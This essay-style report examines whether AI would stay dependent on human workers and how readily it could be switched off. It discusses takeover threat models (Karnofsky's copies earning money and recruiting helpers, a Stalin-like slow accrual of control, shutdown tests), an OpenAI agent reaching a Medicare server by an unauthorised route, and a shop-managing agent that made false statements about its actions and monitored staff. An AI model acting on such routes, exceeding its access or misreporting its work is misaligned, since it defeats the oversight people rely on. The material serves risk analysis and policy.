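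Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for public tips, and staff found the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Other Australians learned of it when the prime minister disclosed it at the United Nations, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports.

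Services Australia therefore found out about the breach twelve weeks after it happened. Apparently nobody knew for up to 54 of those 84 days, and OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before the agency did. A company can restrain its own model as soon as it notices a problem, but a government can't act until it learns of the problem.

This was not an attempt at takeover. The agent seems to have been doing its assigned research by a route that nobody had authorised. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had read patient records or kept its access to the server. The company apologised for the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). An AI that was trying to hide might have gone undetected for longer, but a takeover would involve much more than reading some files, so people would have more chances to notice it.

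People can also notice an attack without knowing who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran that year with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. The participants played the president's national security team after a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they wanted to respond forcefully to deter it from further action, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China immediately. They couldn't do both, and they didn't learn that AI agents were responsible until the second half of the exercise, set a week later.

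### Three sizes of shutdown

The table applies the five tests to switching off one data centre, one company's models and all large-scale AI.

| Test | One data centre | One company's models | All large-scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone must trace the problem to that site | The company will probably know first, and may not tell anyone | Many governments need convincing evidence |
| Agree | The owner, or a court or regulator | The company's managers, or a government | At least the United States and China, and probably others |
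| Withhold | Yes, quickly | Yes, except for copies held elsewhere | Electricity quickly, but through many people; chips slowly |
| Bear the cost | Yes | Usually, if customers can use a rival's models | Uncertain, and harder as reliance grows |
| Replacement | The AI can usually run elsewhere | The AI needs a copy outside the company's control | No robots can yet do all the work |

Shutting down one data centre is the easiest kind of shutdown because a single owner can order it. Participants in RAND's exercises counted isolating suspect data centres among the few steps worth taking no matter who was behind the attack. If Colossus 2, the large site in Memphis, lasts five years, its $35.8 billion price comes to about $20 million a day. Its owner would waste roughly that much by leaving it idle, not counting lost sales, and a large company could afford that for weeks.

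But the shutdown might achieve little. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, as Vox notes, and engineers design online services to keep working when one site fails. The main exception is a model that exists in only one place, perhaps because its developer is still training it. The Medicare breach happened during training, so if OpenAI had noticed straight away, it might well have been able to stop that model completely.

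A company that controls all the copies of its models can stop running them without help from power workers. But its managers have to agree, and they may have the most to lose. A government could overrule them. However, *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants humanity to stop developing AI before it becomes too powerful to control, says that no off switch for advanced AI exists. It also says that nobody knows what would happen if a US president ordered every AI company to shut down.

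Customers can make it hard to withdraw even an old model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users complained that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. The company could switch the model off whenever it liked, but at first it wasn't willing to keep it off over users' objections, even though it had a newer model to offer.

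Competition makes this kind of shutdown less disruptive. A hospital that can move to another company's model the same afternoon doesn't depend much on the first company, just as Emerson's first child depended less on the second after making another friend. MIRI observes that AI is also making it easier to switch suppliers, since it can do much of the work of converting data and rebuilding software. But switching doesn't help if the rivals' models have the same dangerous flaw, and a company can't switch off copies that somebody has stolen or that it has published for anyone to download.

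If the people who run the infrastructure withdrew it from all large-scale AI, the AI would have nowhere else to run at the same scale, and it couldn't yet replace those people. But it would be difficult to get them to act together.

The workers who could organise most easily would have the slowest effect. The key chip engineers are few, but if they stopped work, AI could go on using its existing chips for years. Electricity workers could have an effect much sooner, especially if they disconnected the data centres, but there are far more of them and they work for many different employers.

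Governments wouldn't need a strike if they could order the shutdown themselves. But a country that switched off only its own AI would suffer all the harm of doing so while AI elsewhere kept running. MIRI therefore calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning one that is physically possible but that people shouldn't be expected to take. It recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

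The Edison story is weak evidence about emergencies, because the blackout would only have honoured Edison after his death. Governments do sometimes stop valuable things quickly. On 11 September 2001, American controllers cleared about 4,500 aircraft from the sky within a few hours. In the spring of 2020, about half of the world's people were living under some kind of lockdown, with no world government to order it. But in both cases people were visibly dying, and each country could protect its own citizens to some extent without waiting for the rest. MIRI's doubts are more convincing for a danger that experts still dispute and that one country can't remove by itself.

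Participants in all four runs of RAND's exercises also questioned whether the United States could shut down robots, vehicles and other connected machines on a large scale. They wanted a list of what to unplug first, and they didn't know how much harm a shutdown would do to society. RAND's researchers wrote the scenario, in which AI agents had already spread around the world, so the exercises can't show that a real shutdown would fail. But they suggest that the people who might have to order one don't know whether it would work.

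### RAND's study of last resorts

RAND also looked at how to respond if an AI escaped everyone's control. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. The country could set off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground, shut down the internet, or release other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

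Vermeer thinks none of these is likely to be reliable. The explosions might not damage the right equipment, would do enormous harm to people, and could start a nuclear war. The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely, and even a partial shutdown would disrupt essential services. The programs for fighting a rogue AI don't exist yet and could themselves get out of control. He concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

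These conclusions don't refute the dependence objection. Vermeer assumes an AI that can already survive without human maintainers, which the objector says AI can't do. He also leaves out local steps such as cutting power to data centres, though he says these are probably a critical part of any overall strategy. His paper is better read as a warning to people to use whatever leverage they have before AI stops depending on them.

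### Relying on AI makes it harder to switch off

The fourth test gets harder as people rely on AI more. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an organisation can keep the legal right to stop an AI and physical access to the machines, but still find the AI very difficult to stop because the organisation has no other way of working. MIRI imagines a hospital that saves a hundred patients a week without AI and two hundred with it. Once people are used to the higher number, anyone who proposes removing the AI seems to be proposing to kill a hundred patients a week.

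A little algebra shows how this affects the decision. Suppose there is a probability *p* that AI is about to cause a disaster with a cost of *L*. A shutdown would cost *C* and would prevent the disaster with probability *q*. The shutdown is worth it if *pqL* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*p* > *C*/(*qL*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the disaster would cost $100 trillion, and that a shutdown would cost $1 trillion and have an even chance of preventing it. Officials should then order the shutdown if they think the disaster is more than 2 per cent likely. If growing reliance triples the cost of the shutdown, that threshold rises to 6 per cent. Doubts about whether the shutdown would work also raise the threshold.

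For human extinction, *L* is so large that a shutdown could be justified despite the harm it would cause, even if *p* were tiny. The obstacle is then mostly political. People may disagree about *p*, and those the shutdown would harm, such as the hospital's patients, may not trust the experts who estimate it.

In Emerson's account, people's power advantage over AI would also shrink as they came to need AI more, even if AI kept needing people as much as it does now. A study of AI's robots and supply chains would miss this shift because it would cover only AI's needs.

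People can limit the damage by keeping alternatives. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and practice in switching over. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be central to national AI strategy. Keeping alternatives costs money, and MIRI doubts that competing companies will spend it. It compares two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team that checks every trade the AI recommends, and the other follows the advice without checking. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, the second firm can make far more trades and will drive the first out of business.

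MIRI may be too pessimistic here, because rules can require competitors to pay for the same precautions. American hospitals have to keep and regularly test backup generators that they rarely need. A regulator could likewise require hospitals to work without AI one day a month, but it would have to start while they still had staff who knew how.

### Stalin and the slow route to power

In the online exchange about an AI with one chip and a solar panel, the participant who told that story also compared AI to Joseph Stalin. People say they would shut down an AI if they caught it trying to gain power by bad means. Stalin's colleagues could have said they would jail him if they caught him doing that. Yet he became dictator without superhuman intelligence, and the participant asked why an AI couldn't do the same.

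The sceptic in the exchange answered that Stalin was willing to wait a long time, already held a powerful post in the Communist Party, and rose by making alliances and then breaking them. He also took over a state and industries that other people ran, so he didn't have to build a civilisation from nothing. The sceptic expects any successful AI takeover to happen in much the same way, and thinks the time it takes would be valuable because people could use it to respond.

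Stalin's colleagues had that time and didn't use it. He became the party's general secretary in 1922. In January 1923 Lenin, seriously ill, dictated a note recommending that the party replace Stalin. Senior members heard the note in May 1924, after Lenin's death, and kept Stalin on. Two of the most important, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, supported him because they were more worried about Leon Trotsky. By the time they turned against him in 1925, he had used his position to promote his supporters, and the two were heavily outvoted. By the end of 1929 he had no serious rival left.

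Stalin needed millions of officials, soldiers and workers for as long as he ruled. At least one person saw early that he was dangerous, and the party could have dismissed Stalin in 1924 without losing much, but its leaders didn't agree that he was the main threat. By the time more of them did, he could replace them. Kapp, by contrast, seized Berlin in a day, so everyone could see what he was doing and stop working for him.

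An AI might therefore gain more power by making itself useful to existing institutions than by attacking them. MIRI thinks an AI could do this without any hostile act, because companies and governments will willingly hand over control of important systems to the best AI they can get. The sceptic's answer is reassuring only if people keep checking the systems they have handed over and can still take back control.

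People have some advantages over AI that Stalin's colleagues didn't have over him. They can test an AI before giving it a job, study its workings, and retrain it if they don't like what they find. But Stalin had to find thousands of supporters and keep them loyal, whereas copies of one AI could hold thousands of jobs at once. An AI might therefore need less time to gain control than the seven years Stalin took.

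## Judging whether AI could obtain human labour

Stalin needed millions of people to work for him, but he didn't need their permission to rule. An AI would also need human workers until robots could replace them, but it might not need people to accept it as their ruler.

The claim is plausible because people often work for rulers they don't want. Few French people approved of Germany's occupation of northern France in 1940, but most kept going to work because they had to eat, and many of their factories supplied the German military. Gene Sharp was right that rulers depend on cooperation, but people can cooperate with rulers they don't approve of.

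### Four kinds of labour

People might work for an AI because it pays them, because they don't know what the work is for, because somebody threatens them, or because they want the AI to succeed.

To hire workers, an AI would need money and, at present, a person or company to sign the contract, since an AI can't legally employ anyone. Workers don't have to share their employer's aims, though some leave if they discover aims they object to. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies continued the work.

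People can work unknowingly only on tasks that they can do without understanding the whole. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to produce uranium for the first atomic bomb, and nearly all of them learned this only when the bomb fell. Young women just out of high school sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles in the right range. In a contest, they produced more than the physicists who had developed the machines. But these workers trusted their government in wartime, and the scientists who knew the purpose were also people, several of whom passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

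Coerced work requires somebody to watch the workers and punish them. In 1944 Germany had more than 7 million foreign workers, most of them there by force, and it needed willing guards, policemen and foremen to control them. Two centuries earlier, the philosopher David Hume wrote that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to win over his own guards. An AI could do much of the watching through cameras. But until it had robots that could use force, it would need people to do the punishing, so it couldn't rely on coercion alone.

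Only supporters can know an AI's whole purpose and still be relied on to help. They might believe that an AI would govern better than politicians, or expect a reward when it won, as the Tlaxcalans did from Cortés. Such people are probably rare, but even a murderous group can attract thousands. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained chemists, although most members knew nothing about its weapons.

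A takeover could combine all four. A few supporters with money could hire a much larger number of workers, most of whom would never learn who they were really working for.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the case that AIs could get this help without having bodies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes for the sake of argument that AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. He also assumes that they are no cleverer than people and can do anything a person could do from a computer at home. His argument then runs like this:

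1. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.
2. The copies could do highly paid work and use the money to rent or buy more computers, which would run more copies. There might soon be billions.
3. With these resources they could gain human helpers, some through pay or honest promises and others through deception or threats.
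4. The helpers could provide property and equipment, and from there the AIs could build up enough strength to defeat everyone else.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. He says we ought to be worried if those people were trying to bring down civilisation.

Money doesn't look like the obstacle. At the world average of about $32,000 a year per worker, 30 million workers would cost an AI roughly $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of world output. If 300 million copies of the AI each earned $32,000, they would bring in about ten times as much. That many copies would push down the price of their work, and the companies running them would own the earnings. But those companies would have their own reasons to spend much of the money on chips, electricity and maintenance workers.

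Karnofsky gives good reasons to think that AIs could find some people to act for them, but his case that they could find enough is much weaker. He says little about how many people they would need, with what skills, or for how long. He concedes that people could unplug the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs, though he doesn't find it very comforting. The AIs he describes would need electricity, repairs and spare parts the whole time they were gaining power. People would go on supplying these as part of their ordinary jobs if nobody was alarmed, but if people noticed, the AIs would have to keep that workforce or replace it.

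### AI agents that employ people

AI agents have already started to hire people, though on a tiny scale. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety by letting agents run real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and commissioned a muralist. Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. Andon Labs said of the workers that Luna "knew that she needed them", according to a statement quoted by the trade site Blooloop.

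The company also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held the interviews and made job offers by itself.

Luna has been better at hiring than at managing. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna made false statements about what it had done, monitored its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. One employee told Pirate Wires, in *the first human fired by ai* (2026), that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity".

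That month Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy was no longer in its working memory. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna then recommended a formal warning and, later, dismissal. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Stan quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

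Agents are improving at this kind of work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff, because they planned badly and tried too hard to please customers. Anthropic tested an AI shopkeeper with Andon Labs and found that the shop did better once newer models ran it. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December it was running on the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2. Its failures in the spring and summer are therefore weak evidence about how well today's best models could manage people.

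RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people money for tasks in the physical world. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, its founder presents AI that coordinates physical work as a bigger opportunity than AI that helps people with digital work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, but they found only 303 tasks, few of them completed. Registering takes little effort, so the registrations don't show that half a million people would turn up for work. Still, many people signed up even though they had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them.

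In San Francisco, people took shop jobs knowing that an AI would be their boss. This supports the claim that AI can get labour without general consent to its rule, because nobody asked the staff whether AI should govern anything beyond the shop. But the support is limited, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. It also handles problems the agent can't solve. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists orders and schedule changes that no human approved beforehand, but says it had to turn to the people it calls its "Board" when a checkout tool broke. The case is also limited because shop assistants are much easier to hire than lithography engineers.

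### How much AI-directed labour could produce

AI-directed labour is physical work done by people who follow an AI's instructions. The research group Forethought estimated in 2025 that such labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced the workers. AI instruction might bring ordinary manual workers close to the level of the best, which would roughly double their output. AI management might bring most firms up to the standard of the best-run ones, which would triple output again. People who lost office jobs to AI could move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Together these factors give a 12-fold increase, which Forethought rounds to 10.

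The first factor looks high for simple jobs. In 1990 the psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch reviewed studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. The standard deviation was about 19 per cent of average output in routine jobs and 48 per cent in the most complex ones. If output follows a bell curve, a worker who outperforms 99 per cent of colleagues produces about 1.4 times the average in a routine job and 2.1 times in a complex one. AI would therefore have to make typical workers as productive as the best one in a hundred to double their output, and even that would be enough only in complex jobs.

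One critic of the estimate objected that the best workers may be much further ahead than a bell curve allows. A defender replied that studies clearly find such extreme differences only in fairly elite intellectual jobs. Some evidence suggests that AI advice can close part of the gap between workers. When a company gave its customer-service staff an AI assistant, they resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour, and novices gained far more than experts. But those workers did their jobs by typing, and AI advice can't give a novice welder the steady hand that welding requires.

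The factor of three for better management is the least secure. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Going from average to excellent would therefore raise a plant's productivity by less than a factor of two. The gaps are larger in India and China, but when researchers gave Indian textile mills free management consulting, productivity rose by only 17 per cent in the first year. There is also some double counting, since good firms are productive partly because they have productive workers.

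Doubling the manual workforce has a partial precedent. American manufacturing employment rose by roughly 60 per cent between 1940 and 1943, from about 11 million to more than 17 million. A worldwide doubling would be harder, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Tractors could free many subsistence farmers for factory work, but accountants who lose their jobs might prefer unemployment benefits to foundry work.

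Machine hours also limit output. Steelworks, chemical plants, chip factories and most mines already run day and night, so better workers couldn't make them run longer. Another critic used a rough estimate that light manufacturing runs about 100 hours a week. Running all 168 hours would raise output by about 70 per cent. This critic didn't think factories under AI direction could produce ten times as much of the same goods, but thought the value of their output could rise tenfold if they switched to products such as robots.

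For a rich country, a factor of 10 seems too high. If better workers and better management each raised output by half, and 60 per cent more people did manual work, the combined factor would be 3.6. Poorer countries might gain much more, because their workers and firms start further behind. Forethought accepts that its estimate fits the United States better than it fits poorer countries.

AI direction of workers could weaken their bargaining position even if it raised output by much less. If an AI had learned what an experienced technician knows and could talk a newcomer through the job, the technician would be easier to replace, and a threat to stop work would be less effective. The AI would first have to acquire that knowledge, including whatever the technician had never written down.

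### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Directing workers better would also reduce the number of people needed for the same output. If 30 million people now sustain the world's AIs, for example, doubling each worker's output would reduce the number needed to 15 million. Cotra and Lee's main disagreements include how much further that number could fall.

Ajeya Cotra suggests a halfway stage in which millions of robots do nearly all the physical work and only thousands of people do the rest. The people wouldn't need special skills, since an AI could watch through cameras on their heads and direct them through earpieces. She compares this to almost fully automated factories where somebody still has to pick things up and put them down.

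Timothy B. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory direct people like this a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he rejects the figure of thousands and still guesses that it would need tens of millions. He argues that people would have to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, drag new cable through crawl spaces, cut timber and work in mines. Even if a robot can do 99 per cent of a job, a person has to be there for the remaining 1 per cent, and one person can't cover sites thousands of miles apart. He adds that if a thousand human bodies were enough, an AI wouldn't need people at all, because it could use a thousand unreliable robots and keep repairing or replacing them.

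Lee's point about location is convincing, but it doesn't support a figure of tens of millions of workers. If robots did 99 per cent of the work that 30 million people do now, the rest would occupy 300,000 people. Spreading that work across many sites would raise the number, since covering one post around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week. If 200,000 sites (an invented figure) each needed somebody on hand at all times, the total would be over 800,000. Travelling crews could reduce it. The total would reach tens of millions only if there were millions of such sites, robots did a much smaller share of the work, or the AI kept expanding and hired people as it grew. The last possibility fits Lee's view, since he expects companies to use automation to scale up production.

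Cotra and Lee are arguing about how many people an AI would need, which largely determines what kinds of labour would be enough. Cotra says it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand, because once it needs only thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could sustain it.

If one person in 100,000 would knowingly help an AI take over, it would have about 82,000 supporters worldwide. That would be more than enough if the AI needed a few thousand unskilled workers and could bring them to the right places. But if it needed 30 million, it would have to win over about one person in 270. Needing special skills would make this harder. At one in 100,000, a company the size of TSMC would have about one supporter on average, too few to run a chip factory.

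A plot is also harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that none of *N* people does so is 0.999^*N*. For 1,000 people that is about 37 per cent, and for 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. Millions of people therefore could not keep a conspiracy secret, but it is ordinary to have millions of employees who know nothing of any conspiracy. An AI that had already won wouldn't need secrecy, and it could lose thousands of workers a year to protest as long as enough others stayed.

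### Whether a scattered workforce is hard to persuade

If an AI had to convert every skilled worker to its cause, it would face a serious obstacle, as AI Impacts argues, because there are so many of them in so many places. A quartz miner in North Carolina and a mirror polisher in Germany speak different languages and live under different laws, and no single threat or promise would work on both.

But employers already get these people to work every day without converting anyone. In his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, the American writer Leonard Read pointed out that nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch. Loggers, graphite miners and factory workers each do their part for pay, and most never think about pencils. Software can direct such people too. Millions of drivers in dozens of countries take trips assigned by Uber's software, though Uber's managers are human and drivers can turn trips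 down. An AI that controlled the companies in its supply chain could leave contracts and wages as they were, and most workers would have no reason to notice the change.

AI Impacts' argument is stronger if workers know what they are supporting. French workers under the occupation could expect to live if they stayed out of trouble. People who believed that an AI would kill them once it had enough robots would have much less reason to keep working, and no wage could make up for that. The AI would have to convince them that they would be safe, or find enough people who didn't believe the warnings. The second might not be hard. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and many of them presumably still work for companies that build, power or supply it.

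## Finding which human tasks would have to be replaced

An AI that couldn't hire, trick or force enough people to work for it would need machines to do their jobs. If it only wanted a productive industry, people could keep doing the jobs that are hardest to automate, but to survive without people, it would need a machine for every job essential to its infrastructure, however small.

### A factory that copies itself

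A NASA summer study group faced this problem in 1980 when it considered how to build up industry on the Moon without sending workers. The group's report, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), proposes landing a 100-ton "seed" factory that would dig up lunar soil to build copies of itself. Its ability to do so depends on closure, the degree to which a production system can supply the parts, materials and skills it needs to maintain and copy itself.

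The group split closure into three requirements. The factory must extract and shape every material in its own machines (matter closure), produce enough power in the right form (energy closure), and control every step of the work (information closure). If it falls short on any requirement, it can't copy itself without outside help. For example, a factory that can make everything except ball bearings will stop making copies when it runs out of bearings. A later paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, also treats nearly complete closure of all three kinds as the most critical issue.

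Engineers can fill a gap by adding a machine, but the new machine has parts of its own, and the factory may be unable to make some of those. The process ends only if each part brings in fewer than one new part on average. If a design starts with *N* kinds of part and each kind requires *r* new ones, the factory must eventually make

*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *N*/(1 − *r*)

kinds. From a start of 10,000, that comes to 20,000 if *r* is 0.5 and 100,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. The NASA group was confident that it does end, because industry on Earth, with its human workers, already makes all of its own machines. But nobody in the group knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

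The lunar factory would have to process much more soil to achieve the last few per cent of closure. To get more than 90 per cent of its materials, it would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. To get all of them, it would need 45 kilograms if the design used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 if it used the 84 that American industry uses. The group therefore suggested that a real factory might import the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth. Such imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts", include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

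An AI on Earth would already have the mines, materials and machines, but it would still need human work, much as a lunar factory would need imported parts. The NASA group measured a factory's dependence by dividing the weight of outside supplies by the weight of everything the factory used. A lunar factory that imported only its chips would score close to zero, but it would still stop without them. Likewise, the number of people an AI needs can be a poor measure of how much it depends on them.

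### The work that an automated economy would need

The most detailed attempt to list the human tasks that AI would have to replace is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, and argues that it could also operate robots, which in Binder's view have so far lacked a good enough operator. People have controlled machines from a distance since the late 1940s, when they began to handle radioactive material with remote manipulators.

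Binder uses input-output tables, which economists also use to trace upstream jobs. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of his series, uses American tables to work out how an economy could reproduce its own capital once machines did all the labour. Such an economy would consist mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry. It would have almost no restaurants, schools or hospitals, so it wouldn't need robots that can teach or nurse.

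In July 2026 Binder looked at who does the necessary work today. He used a US government database to break the occupations in these industries into activities, and weighted each activity by the number of people who do it. He then sorted the activities by what a machine would need to do them.

| Kind of task | Share of labour | Examples | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | About 53% | Paperwork, collecting data, coordination | A computer, if anything |
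| Operating machines | 6% | Driving a truck or crane | Sensors and controls on the existing machine |
| Perception | 8% | Reading a gauge, measuring a part | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Manual | 33% | Assembly, pipe-laying, repairs | A body that can move around and handle things |

About half of the manual work takes place in factories, where designers can remove much of the variation that robots handle badly. Another 32 per cent is outdoor work such as construction. The remaining 18 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the labour, is installation, maintenance and repair. Binder thinks this is the hardest to automate, because every breakdown is different and the technician often works in a cramped space around whatever is already there.

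Binder guesses that if people had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few per cent of tasks. Some of these involve flexible cables. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but none can lay out a whole wiring harness. Others have to be done by feel, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange or reaching a screw inside a cabinet. Both kinds are harder in old equipment, because its designers assumed that a person would maintain it.

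Binder proposes redesigning equipment and buildings so that much of this work is no longer needed. A factory can assemble and test a whole power room, then ship it as one unit. A robot can pull out a failed module and take it to a bench, as data-centre technicians already do with servers. New buildings can have cable channels that a machine can reach and connectors that align themselves.

The shares are uncertain because they depend on Binder's judgement of what each activity requires, and he says he didn't grade the construction tasks one by one. He also assumes an AI that can do all remote work, which leaves open how soon such an AI will exist. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 tasks from the same database on four factors, including how much tacit knowledge they take and how much data there is to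 learn from. Maintenance, construction and farming were the least exposed to automation.

Maintenance, the hardest work to automate in this ranking, is also what an AI would need first if it lost its human workers. A power line might come down within days, while the AI could go years without a new chip factory.

### Hands and touch

Many roboticists think manual work is harder than Binder allows. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, calls it pure fantasy to expect humanoid robots to match human hands within decades. Brooks led robotics research at MIT and has built robots for over thirty years. He also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt two-legged ones.

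Brooks's main argument is about touch. The gripping side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that fell on the table, and takes four times as long.

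Most industrial robots still grip with two parallel fingers or a suction cup, and according to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real factory use. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train their robots on videos of people at work, which show how hands move but not how hard they press. Brooks points out that machine learning succeeded with speech and pictures after engineers had spent decades learning to record sound and light, but they have no such tradition for touch. In the University of Oxford's *The science of human touch*, a researcher whose group works on robots with a sense of touch says that robots have long relied on cameras and avoided contact with objects.

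Binder answers that machines can do most jobs without good hands. People who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. An engineer can also bolt a welding torch to a machine's arm, so the machine doesn't need to hold it.

Brooks might accept much of this. He expects plenty of useful robots within fifteen years, many of them with wheels, grippers or suction cups, but he disputes the claim that humanoids can step into human jobs without anyone changing the workplace. Binder and Brooks disagree more about what machines could do in existing buildings than in buildings designed for machines, and an AI that had just lost its human workers would have to start in existing ones.

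The match experiment is also better evidence about whether clumsy robots would be profitable than about whether an AI could survive by relying on them. The woman did light the match, though it took her four times as long. A company wouldn't want a worker that slow, but an AI with no other workers could accept the delay or put four robots on the job. It would fail only at tasks that clumsy hands can't do at all, or can't do in time. Brooks gives the example of reaching into a bag that he can't see into, telling the objects apart and pulling out the one he wants. A technician who feels for a loose connector behind a rack does much the same.

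Some of Brooks's evidence was soon out of date. In September 2025 he cited his colleague Benjie Holson's list of fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do and robots couldn't. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated robots doing most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. When Binder wrote, nobody had yet demonstrated robots doing the tasks on Holson's harder second list.

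Ajeya Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. One way to check is to have a skilled person control the robot remotely. If the person can do the job, the robot's body is good enough for it. Remote operators have used humanoids to load dishwashers and fold laundry, though slowly and clumsily. Failures are harder to interpret because the equipment gives operators almost no sense of force or touch, so they may fail for lack of feedback even when the robot's body is capable of the job.

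### Wear, repairs and know-how

Timothy B. Lee is at least as worried about how long a robot lasts. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Cotra and Lee discuss how a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee gives the example of an elbow motor that wears out within a week, so the owner has to send the robot back to the factory.

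Lee has seen simple machines spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's robots were delivering lunch. The robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that upkeep cost too much for a business with thin margins.

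An AI that had to survive alone would need its robots to do more work than their own upkeep required, though it wouldn't need a profit. Suppose a robot runs for *T* hours between breakdowns, and that finding the fault, making the new part and fitting it takes *h* hours of other robots' work. The fleet spends *h*/*T* of its time on upkeep. A robot that works around the clock and breaks once a week has a *T* of 168. If *h* is 40, upkeep takes 24 per cent of the fleet's time and leaves the rest for power stations and data centres. If *h* is more than 168, the fleet can't keep up with its own repairs.

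Robots that break down every week could therefore be useless to a business and still be enough for an AI. But the robots would have to do the repairs, which is the kind of work they are worst at. *h* also has to include a share of all the work needed to make the new motor, including its copper, magnets and bearings.

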